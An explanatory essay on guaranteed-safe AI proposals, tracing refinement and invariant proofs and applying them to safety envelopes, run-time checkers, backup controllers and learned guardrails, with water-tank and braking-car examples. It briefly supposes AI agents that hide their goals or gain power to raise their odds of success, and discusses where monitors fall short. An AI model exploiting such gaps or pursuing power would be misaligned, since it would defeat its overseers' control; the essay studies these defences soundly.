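# Safety envelopes and free optimization in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

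## Specifications that permit many behaviours

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that their behaviour stays within stated limits, or a proved bound on the probability that it does not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. Some of these proposals prove that every choice in a certain set is acceptable, without proving that the AI chooses well, and leave an unverified optimizer, such as a trained neural network, to pick from the set. Computer scientists worked out this reasoning between the late 1960s and the 1980s, when they wanted to define exactly what makes a program a correct implementation of a specification.

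A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours are acceptable. In its simplest form it is a relation, a set of pairs that each match a situation with an acceptable outcome. One situation can appear in many pairs. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) gives the example of a specification that sets a variable to some value between 0 and 9, and another that requires a square root to within a chosen error. MIT's programming course *6.005 — Software Construction* uses the example of finding a position in a list at which a given value occurs. If the value occurs more than once, a program that scans from the front and one that scans from the back return different positions, but both meet the specification.

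People write such specifications because they often have no reason to care which outcome occurs, and requiring one would rule out implementations that are faster, cheaper or not yet invented. Back and von Wright connect this to information hiding, in which designers of large systems disclose as little as possible about how each part behaves so that they can change it later without breaking the others.

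A specification is called nondeterministic when it leaves open which of several outcomes occurs and assigns them no probabilities. A program that satisfies it can still be predictable. Each of the two list searches returns the same position every time it runs on the same list, which is why MIT prefers to call the specification "underdetermined".

Consider a tank that holds ten litres, with the specification that it must not overflow. Each minute a controller picks one of four pump settings: drain one litre, do nothing, add one litre, or add two. Rain may then add another litre. If the level is *h* litres and the pump changes it by *a*, the worst case after rain is *h* + *a* + 1, so the specification permits exactly those settings for which *h* + *a* + 1 ≤ 10. It permits all four settings up to seven litres, three at eight litres (drain, do nothing, or add one), two at nine (drain or do nothing),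 and only draining at ten.

### Refinement

A system refines a specification when the specification permits all of the system's behaviours. In terms of sets, everything the system might do in each situation must belong to the set of outcomes permitted there. *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) rebuilds the basic theory of programming on elementary set theory, with a single concept for programs and specifications, and defines both correctness and refinement using only the ordinary subset operator.

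When a specification covers only some situations, a refinement must handle all of those and may also handle others. Within the covered situations, it may remove allowed outcomes but not add any. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) gives an example with four states, numbered 0 to 3. The specification covers only states 1 and 2. From 1 the system may go to 0, 1 or 2, and from 2 it may go to 1, 2 or 3. The proposed refinement goes only to 1 or 2 from either of these states. It is valid even though it also defines behaviour from 0 and 3, where the specification requires nothing.

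The refinement calculus, which Ralph-Johan Back, Carroll Morgan and Joe Morris developed in closely related versions, approaches the same relation from the user's side. It builds on Edsger Dijkstra's notion of a weakest precondition. Let *Q* be a postcondition, meaning any condition on the final state. Then wp(*S*, *Q*) is the set of starting situations from which *S* is certain to finish, and to finish with *Q* true. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, use it for this definition:

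*S* is refined by *T* when, for every postcondition *Q*, wp(*S*, *Q*) implies wp(*T*, *Q*).

*T* gives a user every guarantee that *S* gave. One of their examples is a program that may halve an even number and may divide a multiple of three by three. Given 6, it can return either 3 or 2. For 7, neither rule applies, so the program guarantees nothing, not even that it will finish. A second program halves even numbers and divides all others by three, rounding down. It always returns 3 for 6 and 2 for 7. The two programs behave differently, but the second is an acceptable substitute for the first because it meets every guarantee that the first provides.

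The tank at eight litres shows that the two definitions approve the same controllers.

| Controller at eight litres | Are all its settings permitted? | Does it guarantee everything the specification guarantees? |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds one litre | Yes | Yes |
| Drains or does nothing, unpredictably | Yes | Yes |
| Adds one litre or two, unpredictably | No | No: it may add more than one litre |
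| Always adds two litres | No | No: it adds more than one litre |

Four settings allow sixteen conditions on which setting occurs, one for each subset. The specification guarantees only two of them: that the setting is one of the permitted three and, trivially, that it is one of the four. A controller that guarantees the first can use only the permitted three, so it satisfies inclusion. Conversely, if a controller uses only those three settings, anything true of all three is true of whatever it does. Both definitions therefore approve the same seven of the fifteen non-empty sets of settings a controller might draw from. The argument holds for any number of outcomes.

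The empty set passes both tests too, but only because a program with no outcome never produces a forbidden one. Morgan and colleagues call such programs miracles. They refine every specification, but nobody can build one. Morgan and colleagues therefore add a feasibility test, which requires a specification to permit at least one outcome in every situation it covers. If the tank had no drain, the specification would fail this test, because at ten litres even doing nothing would risk an overflow, leaving no permitted setting.

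Refining one fragment of a program in place also refines the whole program, a fact Morgan and colleagues call "well-known but crucial". Engineers can therefore prove a system correct using a specification in place of a part that nobody has written yet. Once the part is written, they only have to show that it refines its specification.

### Whose choice it is

A user of the tank controller cannot tell which permitted setting it will pick, so to be certain of a result, the user has to check it against every permitted setting. Back and von Wright describe the situation as a game between an angel, who wants the postcondition to come true, and a demon, who makes the choices that the angel does not control. The angel can be sure of the result only with a strategy that wins against every move of the demon. The standard term for this kind of choice is therefore demonic nondeterminism. The demon need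 not be malicious. Back and von Wright write that other parties may "just have different priorities", but that anyone who wants certainty has to be "prepared for the worst".

This pessimism on the user's side gives the implementer freedom. The proof covers every permitted choice, so it holds however the implementer chooses. The tank's owner may add water as fast as the specification allows, or only when electricity is cheap, or on the output of a neural network that nobody understands, and the tank will not overflow in any of these cases. Back and von Wright point out that a computer's behaviour will look arbitrary from outside even if hidden internal information completely determines it, and their theory treats the behaviour as a free choice either way. The argument applies only to conditions on single outcomes or single executions, and refinement does not preserve some requirements on the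 whole set of possible behaviours.

Rain is also nondeterministic. The specification leaves open whether the extra litre arrives, again without a probability, but the implementer cannot decide whether it arrives. A controller that relies on a dry forecast to add two litres at the eight-litre mark is therefore not a refinement, however good the forecast.

In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) lists sources of nondeterminism in programs that include both kinds. One is generality, where the author of an abstract program wants to allow several implementations. Others are user input, failing hardware and uncertain timing. An engineer can remove the first by choosing one implementation, but has to make the program work despite the others. Lamport's example of timing has *N* processes that share a number *x*, which starts at 0. Each process reads *x* and then writes back one more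 than it read. *x* ends at *N* if the processes take turns, but at 1 if all of them read before any of them writes. Someone who writes the code for one process can't control which of these happens.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, assume almost nothing about the programs that run on top of it. They model a user program as able to change, in any way, whatever part of the state it can reach. The mathematics treats the implementer's choices and the environment's choices alike, since the proof has to hold for all of them. The difference is that an engineer can later rule out some of the implementer's choices, but not the environment's.

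The choices that belong to the environment depend on which component one is building. Back and von Wright give the example of a client that sends requests to a server. The client's programmer must guard against every choice the server might make, and the server's programmer against every input the client might send.

### Safety, liveness and invariants

A controller that runs for years produces a sequence of states rather than a single outcome. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent an execution as an infinite sequence of states; if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. This is the same inclusion condition as for single outcomes, applied to whole executions.

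A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and the bad thing must be irremediable. Whenever an execution violates the property, some finite opening stretch of it is already beyond repair. In symbols, with σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first *i* states and *P* for the property:

if σ ∉ *P*, then there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β.

Bad things of this kind include overflow, a program halting with a wrong answer, and two processes simultaneously using a resource meant for one.

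A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of an execution can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Formally, every finite sequence α has some continuation β for which αβ ∈ *P*. For example, a liveness property might require that the tank is half full at some time, or that every request eventually gets a response. If the response has a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property, because an observer can see when the deadline passes without a response.

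In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) sums up safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety is easy to achieve without liveness. Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Similarly, a controller that drains the tank every minute will never let it overflow, but it will leave little water for anyone to use. Writers on AI often use "safety" more broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues say they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not the narrower class that Alpern and Schneider defined.

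The usual way to prove a safety property over an unlimited number of steps is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. The proof is by induction. For the tank, the invariant is *h* ≤ 10, which holds at the start if the tank is empty. Suppose it holds at some later minute. Draining is then still permitted, so the controller always has a setting to choose. The specification permits only settings with *h* + *a* + 1 ≤ 10, and the rain *r* is 0 or 1, so the new level *h* + *a* + *r* is at most 10. This proof covers every possible history of the tank and does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted settings.

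Invariants are usually harder to find than this. A condition can be true in every state that a system reaches and still fail the second part of the induction. In Lamport's example with the shared number, *x* never exceeds *N*, but that fact alone does not rule out a state in which a process has read the value *N* and is about to write *N* + 1, even though such a state never arises. Lamport uses a stronger invariant, which states that neither *x* nor any number that a process has read and not yet used exceeds the number of processes that have finished. Every step preserves this condition, and the original bound follows from it. Lamport says that writing invariants that work takes practice, and that he does not know how well the tools for finding them automatically would do on industrial examples.

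Proving liveness requires a different method, which Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument. Typically, one finds a quantity that shrinks as the system approaches the good event and cannot shrink forever.

An invariant proved for a specification also holds for every refinement of it. Lamport states this as a theorem that also covers cases where the specification and the refinement represent the same data differently. The AI proposals rely on the same property. Their designers write a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings and includes everything the environment might do. They then specify the safety envelope, the set of actions permitted in each situation. They verify once that every action in the envelope keeps the invariant true under everything the world model allows. An optimizer can then choose actions inside the envelope,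 for any objective and by any method. As long as some mechanism holds the optimizer to the permitted actions, the designers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

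## What the proposals verify and what they leave free

A safety envelope limits an optimizer only if something enforces it, and the published proposals do this in two ways. Engineers can train a policy, a rule that turns a system's observations into its next action, and prove before deployment that every action it takes will be acceptable. Or they can install a checker that examines each action while the system runs and hands control to a simpler controller when it cannot approve one. Several of the documents describe both methods without distinguishing them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), for example, mentions in a single sentence that people can verify safety proofs beforehand or while actions are under way. The choice of method determines when the optimizer is free to choose and what tradeoffs that freedom brings.

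### A definition that covers both

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system broadly enough to include either design. It consists of a policy π, a world model *m*, a specification ψ and a verifier *V*. For every state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution expresses ordinary risk. The set is unweighted and expresses Knightian uncertainty, because the modellers cannot say which distribution is right. The guarantee must therefore hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

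The specification assigns each policy, in each world model, a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it lies in a permissible set. For the water tank, the number might be the probability of a year without an overflow, and the permissible set might be 0.999 and above. A policy that keeps the tank nearly full and one that keeps it nearly empty can then both qualify. This is refinement applied to whole policies, because the definition separates the permitted ones from the rest without ranking them.

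The definition does not restrict how anyone produces the policy, and the AI at the core can stay uninterpretable. The world model, however, has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much. Dalrymple and colleagues think an intelligible world model may still be easier to get than an intelligible policy. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, but leave it as an empirical question whether other domains are like chess.

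Dalrymple and colleagues describe grades of each component and order them by how much safety each would give if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to build.

| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: human experts fully audit probabilistic models of cause and effect | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
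| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The definition admits verifiers whose estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, so a system can count as "guaranteed safe" without a guarantee that applies when it is switched on. According to the same paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. At level 8, engineers know how fast the estimate converges, so they can stop after a finite time and say how much they have not covered. At level 9, they have a proved upper bound on the probability of failure.

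A specification at the top of the scale would encode everything people might want. This is an odd ideal for proposals of this kind, because it would leave the optimizer little to decide. The plans described below use less comprehensive specifications.

### Certifying the policy before it runs

David Dalrymple had described such a plan in December 2022, writing under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted AI powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous system, without the AI itself causing a catastrophe. The plan keeps three activities apart: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. It depends on four hypotheses:

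- Scientific sufficiency: an AI can learn a world model that is accurate enough for this task and that people understand as well as they understand existing science.
- Deontic sufficiency: people can identify understandable features of how the world unfolds over a finite period such that, if all of them are near zero, humanity very probably survives. Existing or foreseeable technology can bring them to zero.
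- Model-checking feasibility: developers can train policies whose behaviour a formally verified algorithm can bound with high confidence, and can do so early enough that a sufficiently large coalition prefers this approach.
- Time-bounded optimization: a time limit on the AI's task can keep even a high-performing agent from locking in the future.

All four seem plausible to davidad, but he calls himself "pretty confident" only about the last. He also expects that if one of them fails, people will find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a disaster.

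Under the third hypothesis, highly capable AI may guide the checker's search for a bound, but only in ways that affect the amount of computing needed, not the correctness of the answer. An AI that suggests a useless place to look wastes time, but it cannot get a false bound accepted if the checker is sound. The people involved therefore have to trust the checker, the world model and the chosen features, but not the AI that trains the policy or the AI that helps to verify it.

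*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, a later post by Dalrymple, describes an extreme version of this. A superintelligent search runs in a sealed computing environment and outputs only a plan, in the form of a much smaller neural network, with a proof that the plan meets the specification. People don't need to understand the plan. They read the specification and the vocabulary it is written in, because scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. Dalrymple would also limit the complexity of the plans so that they have no room for a hidden copy of the search system. The proof does not cover the search that produced the plan, so the safety of the search depends on the sealed environment.

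In 2024 the idea became a publicly funded British programme, directed by Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called the workflow a gatekeeper and gave AI three jobs in it. First, an AI system helps experts write specifications and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. A specification might, for instance, limit the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A second AI system searches for proofs of probability bounds and produces certificates, records that let a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the search. Third, a training process adapts a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

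Human teams audit the world model because everything else depends on it. Dalrymple calls it the "root of trust" for the certification. If the model leaves out a way for the system to cause harm, even a flawless certificate will not cover it. The workflow mostly concerns training and certifying a network before deployment, although the thesis introduces the "gatekeeper" as an AI that keeps an agent within agreed limits, and the name suggests a guard who inspects every action.

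Tegmark and Omohundro put the optimizer further from the running system. They define a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets formal specifications. Their main building block is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and provably compliant hardware would run only such programs. AI may discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, but humans keep control of the specification, and no AI writes the proof checker. The checker can be small. The one for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python.

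Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and AI would then rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are strong at learning tasks, not at executing them. As an example of ordinary methods outperforming networks, they give low-dimensional interpolation, a much smaller task than anything a general AI system does.

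Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is sufficient. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it has some safety property, there must be a way to violate the property, and a capable AI may find it. This is correct for a fixed, finite description of a computer, since a proof could in principle check every state. But such a proof may be far too long to find, and failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw. The description also has to match the physical machine. They accept this requirement and list provable detection of every physically possible attack on the hardware as an open problem.

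Part of their proposal is to check actions instead. They use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal rule before a device acts. For example, a DNA synthesizer would make a sequence only after receiving a proof of safety. The sequence's designer could have used any method.

### Checking each action

For systems that act continuously, Dalrymple proposes putting a verifier inside the running system, if it is fast enough to keep up. A main policy, trained for high performance, chooses the actions. When verification fails, a backup policy takes over. The backup performs the task less well but satisfies the safety specification in a wider range of situations. A component that blocks or replaces unacceptable actions is called a shield. Using a shield during training also keeps the policy from wasting time on actions that the verifier would reject.

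In the tank example, certifying a trained pump controller in advance can take far more computation than checking it at run time. To certify it, engineers have to establish that it picks a permitted setting in every situation it could meet. If it reads only the water level in whole litres, there are eleven cases. If it also reads twenty on-off sensors, each level has 2²⁰ cases, about a million, and each further sensor doubles the number. Verification tools can often treat many cases together, but Dalrymple gives exponential computation as the reason to prefer run-time checks. The run-time checker ignores the twenty sensors. Once a minute it tests whether the proposed setting is permitted at the current level, and it drains the tank if not, so the invariant *h* ≤ 10 holds whatever the network proposes.

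Only the run-time checker lets the owner retrain the network without a new proof. It checks actions rather than the policy, so the optimizer can keep choosing for as long as the system operates. A certificate issued in advance does not cover a retrained network, which is a new policy, so the optimizer chooses only during training and the certified policy then stays fixed.

This freedom requires a backup that works from every state the checker allows the system to reach, and many systems have nothing as simple as a drain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe. The two designs also fail differently. If nobody can certify a policy, it isn't deployed. If a run-time checker keeps rejecting the optimizer's actions, the system stays safe but operates mostly on its backup, like a tank that drains every minute. Designers can better predict how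 well a policy will perform when they have certified and tested it in advance.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period leaves less to verify. If the period is a single action, certifying a plan in advance becomes checking each action, and the safe mode serves as the backup controller.

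A run-time monitor can also check the world model, by comparing it with incoming data and raising an alarm when the two disagree. The documents do not always distinguish this from checking actions. Dalrymple recommends checking the model this way even for a fully certified network. The alarm means that an assumption behind the proof may be false, so a backup that relies on the same assumption is no help. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system a more restricted specification and a separate world model that makes weaker assumptions about the road, so its guarantee is weaker but holds in more situations.

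### A checker that is itself learned

In all of these designs the checker is simple or verified. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to learn it. Their Scientist AI is a system that they would train to explain data and estimate probabilities, and not to pursue goals. As a guardrail, it would examine what another AI wants to do in three steps:

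1. It generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it rejects the action.

After a rejection, the task could go to a simpler AI with narrower limits. When the stakes are high, a second Scientist AI could check the first.

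The second step is strict because every interpretation must permit an action for it to be safe under all of them. Adding an interpretation can shrink the set of such actions but never enlarge it, and if the interpretations disagree enough, no action is left, as with the full tank with no drain. The threshold softens this, because an unlikely interpretation adds little to the estimated risk. But a guardrail that accounts for ambiguity will sometimes reject everything the more capable AI proposes, so the quality of the simpler fallback matters.

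The guardrail provides an estimate, not a proof. Bengio and colleagues would train the estimator to approach a unique correct answer as computation increases, but they acknowledge that any real network will fall short in two ways. It may find roughly the right theory but get the details wrong. Engineers can estimate these errors and allow for them with a more cautious threshold. Or it may miss a good theory entirely. Bengio and colleagues compare this to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where the searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Supplying every theory that human scientists have proposed ensures that the network considers those theories, but the right one may not be among them. Convergence at an unknown rate belongs at about level 6 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, below the level needed for strong guarantees.

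A threshold for single actions also does not cap the total risk. If each of a thousand actions carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether such a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, particularly against an agent that hides its goals. In the short term they would build it from existing language models, which they describe as "not perfectly reliable". They also propose using it before deployment to find dangerous cases in an agent's policy and suggest changes.

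The proposals differ in their trusted bases, meaning everything that the guarantee depends on but the proof does not establish.

| Proposal | What the proof or estimate covers | Main items in the trusted base | What unverified search supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad's Open Agency Architecture | Bounds on how a trained policy behaves in the world model | The world model and the features that stand for catastrophe | The policy, and shortcuts for the checker |
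| Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant systems | A program or a physical action meets its specification | The specification, the proof checker, and the models of hardware and attackers | Algorithms, code and proofs |
| Dalrymple's gatekeeper | Probability bounds for a trained network, with or without a run-time checker and backup | The audited world model and specifications | The network, the certificates and drafts of the world model |
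| The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues | An estimate of the risk of each action | The learned estimator and its range of theories, the threshold and the fallback | Whatever the other AI proposes |

### Specifications that a system can satisfy completely

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to include a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, only if the score is bounded. They explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, to relieve optimization pressure. Suppose the tank's owner asked for as much stored water as possible. A plan that stored more water would always score higher, and eventually the higher-scoring plans would involve flooding the valley. The harder the optimizer searches, the more likely it is to reach plans for which the world model is wrong or the formula no longer matches what the owner meant. If the requirement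 is instead that the tank must not overflow, a plan can fully meet it, and the specification gives no reason to look for anything more extreme.

A bound on the score is necessary for this but not sufficient. The score 1 − 1/*x* keeps rising as *x* grows but never reaches 1, so there is always a better plan. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* similarly warns that even when the goal is a yes or no, an AI in an uncertain world can always make success a little likelier by gaining more power. He would therefore stop giving credit above some reasonable probability, such as 98 per cent. The Open Agency plan had included the same idea in its second hypothesis, which requires that it be feasible to bring the dangerous features to zero.

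The pressure discussed so far comes from the specification. An optimizer that also pursues its own objective inside the envelope, such as profit from selling the water, is still under pressure from that objective after it meets every safety requirement.

In the Open Agency plan, Dalrymple also proposes to restrict the specification to the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and to leave out human values as a whole. He argues that people judge outcomes inconsistently, from person to person and from one occasion to the next, so they have no settled standard to write down. He looks for a formal property, *Q*, which implies that some of the worst outcomes stay limited and that everyone keeps a basic minimum, for example enough resources for their previous standard of living. *Q* can be conservative, excluding many good futures, as long as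 it admits no catastrophic one. Dalrymple compares it to law, which has reduced harm by drawing explicit lines around things that are definitely bad.

The narrower target also makes some mistakes recoverable. Dalrymple would build in a shutdown timer so that people can regularly change course. If *Q* leaves out something valuable, they can add it for the next period. Meanwhile, they can work on the harder problem of human values at less risk. This works only if *Q* is good enough to keep most people alive and mentally intact until the timer runs out.

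"Mentally intact" may be as hard to define as the values that the plan tries to avoid defining. One commenter on the post asked how anybody could specify the absence of AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane without first knowing which arguments mislead people. Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent search may output only arguments that a plan meets the specification. Arguments about what is good would take place earlier, while people write the specification with the help of AI systems no smarter than they are. He would also penalize plans that make the world diverge from its course without powerful AI, and he would leave human behaviour unconstrained in the world model, so that a plan cannot depend on people reacting in a particular way. The commenter then asked what "divergence" means, given that anything useful an AI does will have countless side effects on people.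 The post does not define the term. Specifying only the absence of catastrophe is a smaller task, but defining catastrophe still requires judgements about values.

### What became of the plan

The 2024 programme set out to test whether this approach could work and whether anyone would want to use it. Dalrymple planned a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications. He also wanted a learned controller, at first in simulation, that had verified safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals, and then an organization that used such a system in production. The larger political aim was cooperation between competing states and companies. In a simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation could become their rational choice if developers could get more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI while using powerful systems only with quantitative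 guarantees, and if the dangerous period would end within 15 years. This result depends on the model's assumptions.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop anyway, and that the selection would probably have ended with no winner. ARIA instead broadened the software toolkit from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

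In a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tooling. Another reason she gives for the change of direction is that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As the tools mature, possible applications still include a main controller with a run-time monitor and a backup controller. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

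The thesis of May 2026 consists of plans, and its evidence that verified software withstands attack comes from HACMS, an older American military programme. Verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood attacks by expert teams on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The proofs covered conventional software, not a learned controller.

The pivot also changes what the guarantee applies to. In the original plan, people would prove limits on an AI system that acts in the world, whereas in the new one, AI agents write software and proofs, and people verify them. A verified firewall can be trustworthy whatever wrote it, but its proof places no limit on what the agent does elsewhere. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will still have to audit. She also writes that people don't need to trust the agents blindly, but that how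 much the agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

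## Proofs that every permitted choice is safe

Designs that check each action while the system runs rely on one theorem. If every permitted action preserves an invariant, and the envelope always permits at least one action, the system stays safe whichever permitted actions the optimizer picks. The proof generalizes the induction for the water tank. It is harder to find an envelope that satisfies the theorem's assumptions and still permits enough actions for the optimizer to be useful.

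### The theorem and its assumptions

Let *I* be the set of states that satisfy the invariant and *E*(*s*) the set of actions that the envelope permits in state *s*. Let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that the world model allows to follow when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The theorem has six assumptions:

1. The system starts in a state in *I*.
2. Every state in *I* is acceptable.
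3. If *s* is in *I* and *a* is in *E*(*s*), then every state in *N*(*s*, *a*) is in *I*.
4. If *s* is in *I*, then *E*(*s*) contains at least one action.
5. The action that takes effect in state *s* belongs to *E*(*s*).
6. The state that actually follows belongs to *N*(*s*, *a*).

The system starts in *I* by assumption 1. Suppose that after some number of steps it is in a state *s* in *I*. The optimizer has at least one permitted action to choose by assumption 4, and the action *a* that takes effect is permitted by assumption 5. The next state belongs to *N*(*s*, *a*) by assumption 6, and that set lies inside *I* by assumption 3, so the next state is also in *I*. By induction, every state the system reaches is in *I* and is therefore acceptable by assumption 2.

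As with the tank, the proof does not depend on how the optimizer chooses, so a more capable optimizer may take a different path but will still stay within *I*. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for AI agents that use software tools.

Assumption 4 is the feasibility test for specifications, applied to every state in *I*. It matters in a physical system because the system can keep changing even when no action is permitted. A car, for example, keeps moving.

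Assumption 5 requires an enforcement mechanism that works, acts in time and correctly identifies the true state. If the tank's gauge may be off by a litre either way, the envelope can permit only settings that are safe at every level consistent with the reading, so a reading of eight must be treated as nine. The tank is an easy case, but Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that a closely related control problem, which is easy to solve when the controller observes everything, is computationally intractable in general when it does not.

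Assumption 6 requires the world model to cover everything that can happen, including side effects of running the optimizer. If a neural network's heavy computing drained the battery that powers a car's brakes, the network could cause a crash while choosing only permitted actions.

### A braking car

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds its controller chooses to brake at 5 m/s², coast at constant speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². The specification requires the gap *d* to stay above zero. This condition is not an invariant, because a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres hasn't hit the obstacle yet but can no longer avoid it.

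Braking to a stop from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 5) = *v*²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The invariant is therefore *d* > *v*²/10. The difference *d* − *v*²/10 is the car's margin, the gap that would remain if it braked to a stop immediately. The envelope permits an action if the margin will still be positive 0.1 seconds later. At 20 m/s this gives three rules:

- Accelerating moves the car 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and raises its speed to 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres, so the car may accelerate only if the gap is more than 42.81 metres.
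- Coasting moves the car 2 metres and leaves the stopping distance at 40, so the gap must be more than 42.0 metres.
- Braking costs no margin, because the margin already allows for it. The car may brake whenever the invariant holds, and below 42 metres it must.

The rule for braking establishes assumption 4. For assumption 3, the proof must also rule out a collision in the time between two decisions. With acceleration *a*, the margin shrinks at a rate of *v*(1 + *a*/5), which is zero when braking, *v* when coasting and 1.4*v* when accelerating. The margin never grows, so if it is positive at the end of the interval, it was positive throughout. For the same reason, the controller can safely decide early.

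Now let two optimizers each start with a gap of 50 metres. The cautious one brakes immediately and stops after 4 seconds with 10 metres to spare. The hurried one accelerates whenever it may, coasts if it may not accelerate, and brakes only when it has to. Its first four decisions are:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed to accelerate (m) | Gap needed to coast (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
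| 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.00 | 42.81 | 42.00 | Accelerate |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 47.99 | 43.65 | 42.82 | Accelerate |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 45.96 | 44.49 | 43.66 | Accelerate |
| 0.3 | 20.6 | 43.91 | 45.33 | 44.50 | Brake |

From then on it brakes, except for two moments at lower speeds when its margin lets it coast for a tenth of a second. It stops after about 4.6 seconds, 4 millimetres from the obstacle. This is safe under the specification, which requires only a positive gap. An owner who wants two metres of clearance has to specify it, which raises every threshold by two metres.

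A car that follows another car needs a slightly different calculation, because the obstacle is moving and may brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) derives a minimum following distance from the two speeds. Its proof shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that these rules for following another car prevent collisions and are optimal.

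### The largest envelope

An envelope that forces the car to brake always would also satisfy the theorem, but it would leave no choices to optimize over. Designers therefore want the most permissive envelope that is still safe. When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts with the set of all acceptable states, removes each state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats until a round removes nothing. In each remaining state, the envelope then permits every action that cannot lead outside the set.

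Suppose the tank's drain jams whenever the level is above eight litres. The acceptable levels are 0 to 10. At ten litres, even doing nothing risks an overflow if it rains, so the first round removes ten. At nine, doing nothing risks reaching ten, so the second round removes nine. At eight, the drain still works and the level cannot rise, so the third round removes nothing. The levels 0 to 8 remain, and the envelope permits a setting *a* when *h* + *a* + 1 ≤ 8. If the tank had no drain, the procedure would remove every level, one by one, from ten down to zero. An empty result means that no controller can guarantee safety from any starting level.

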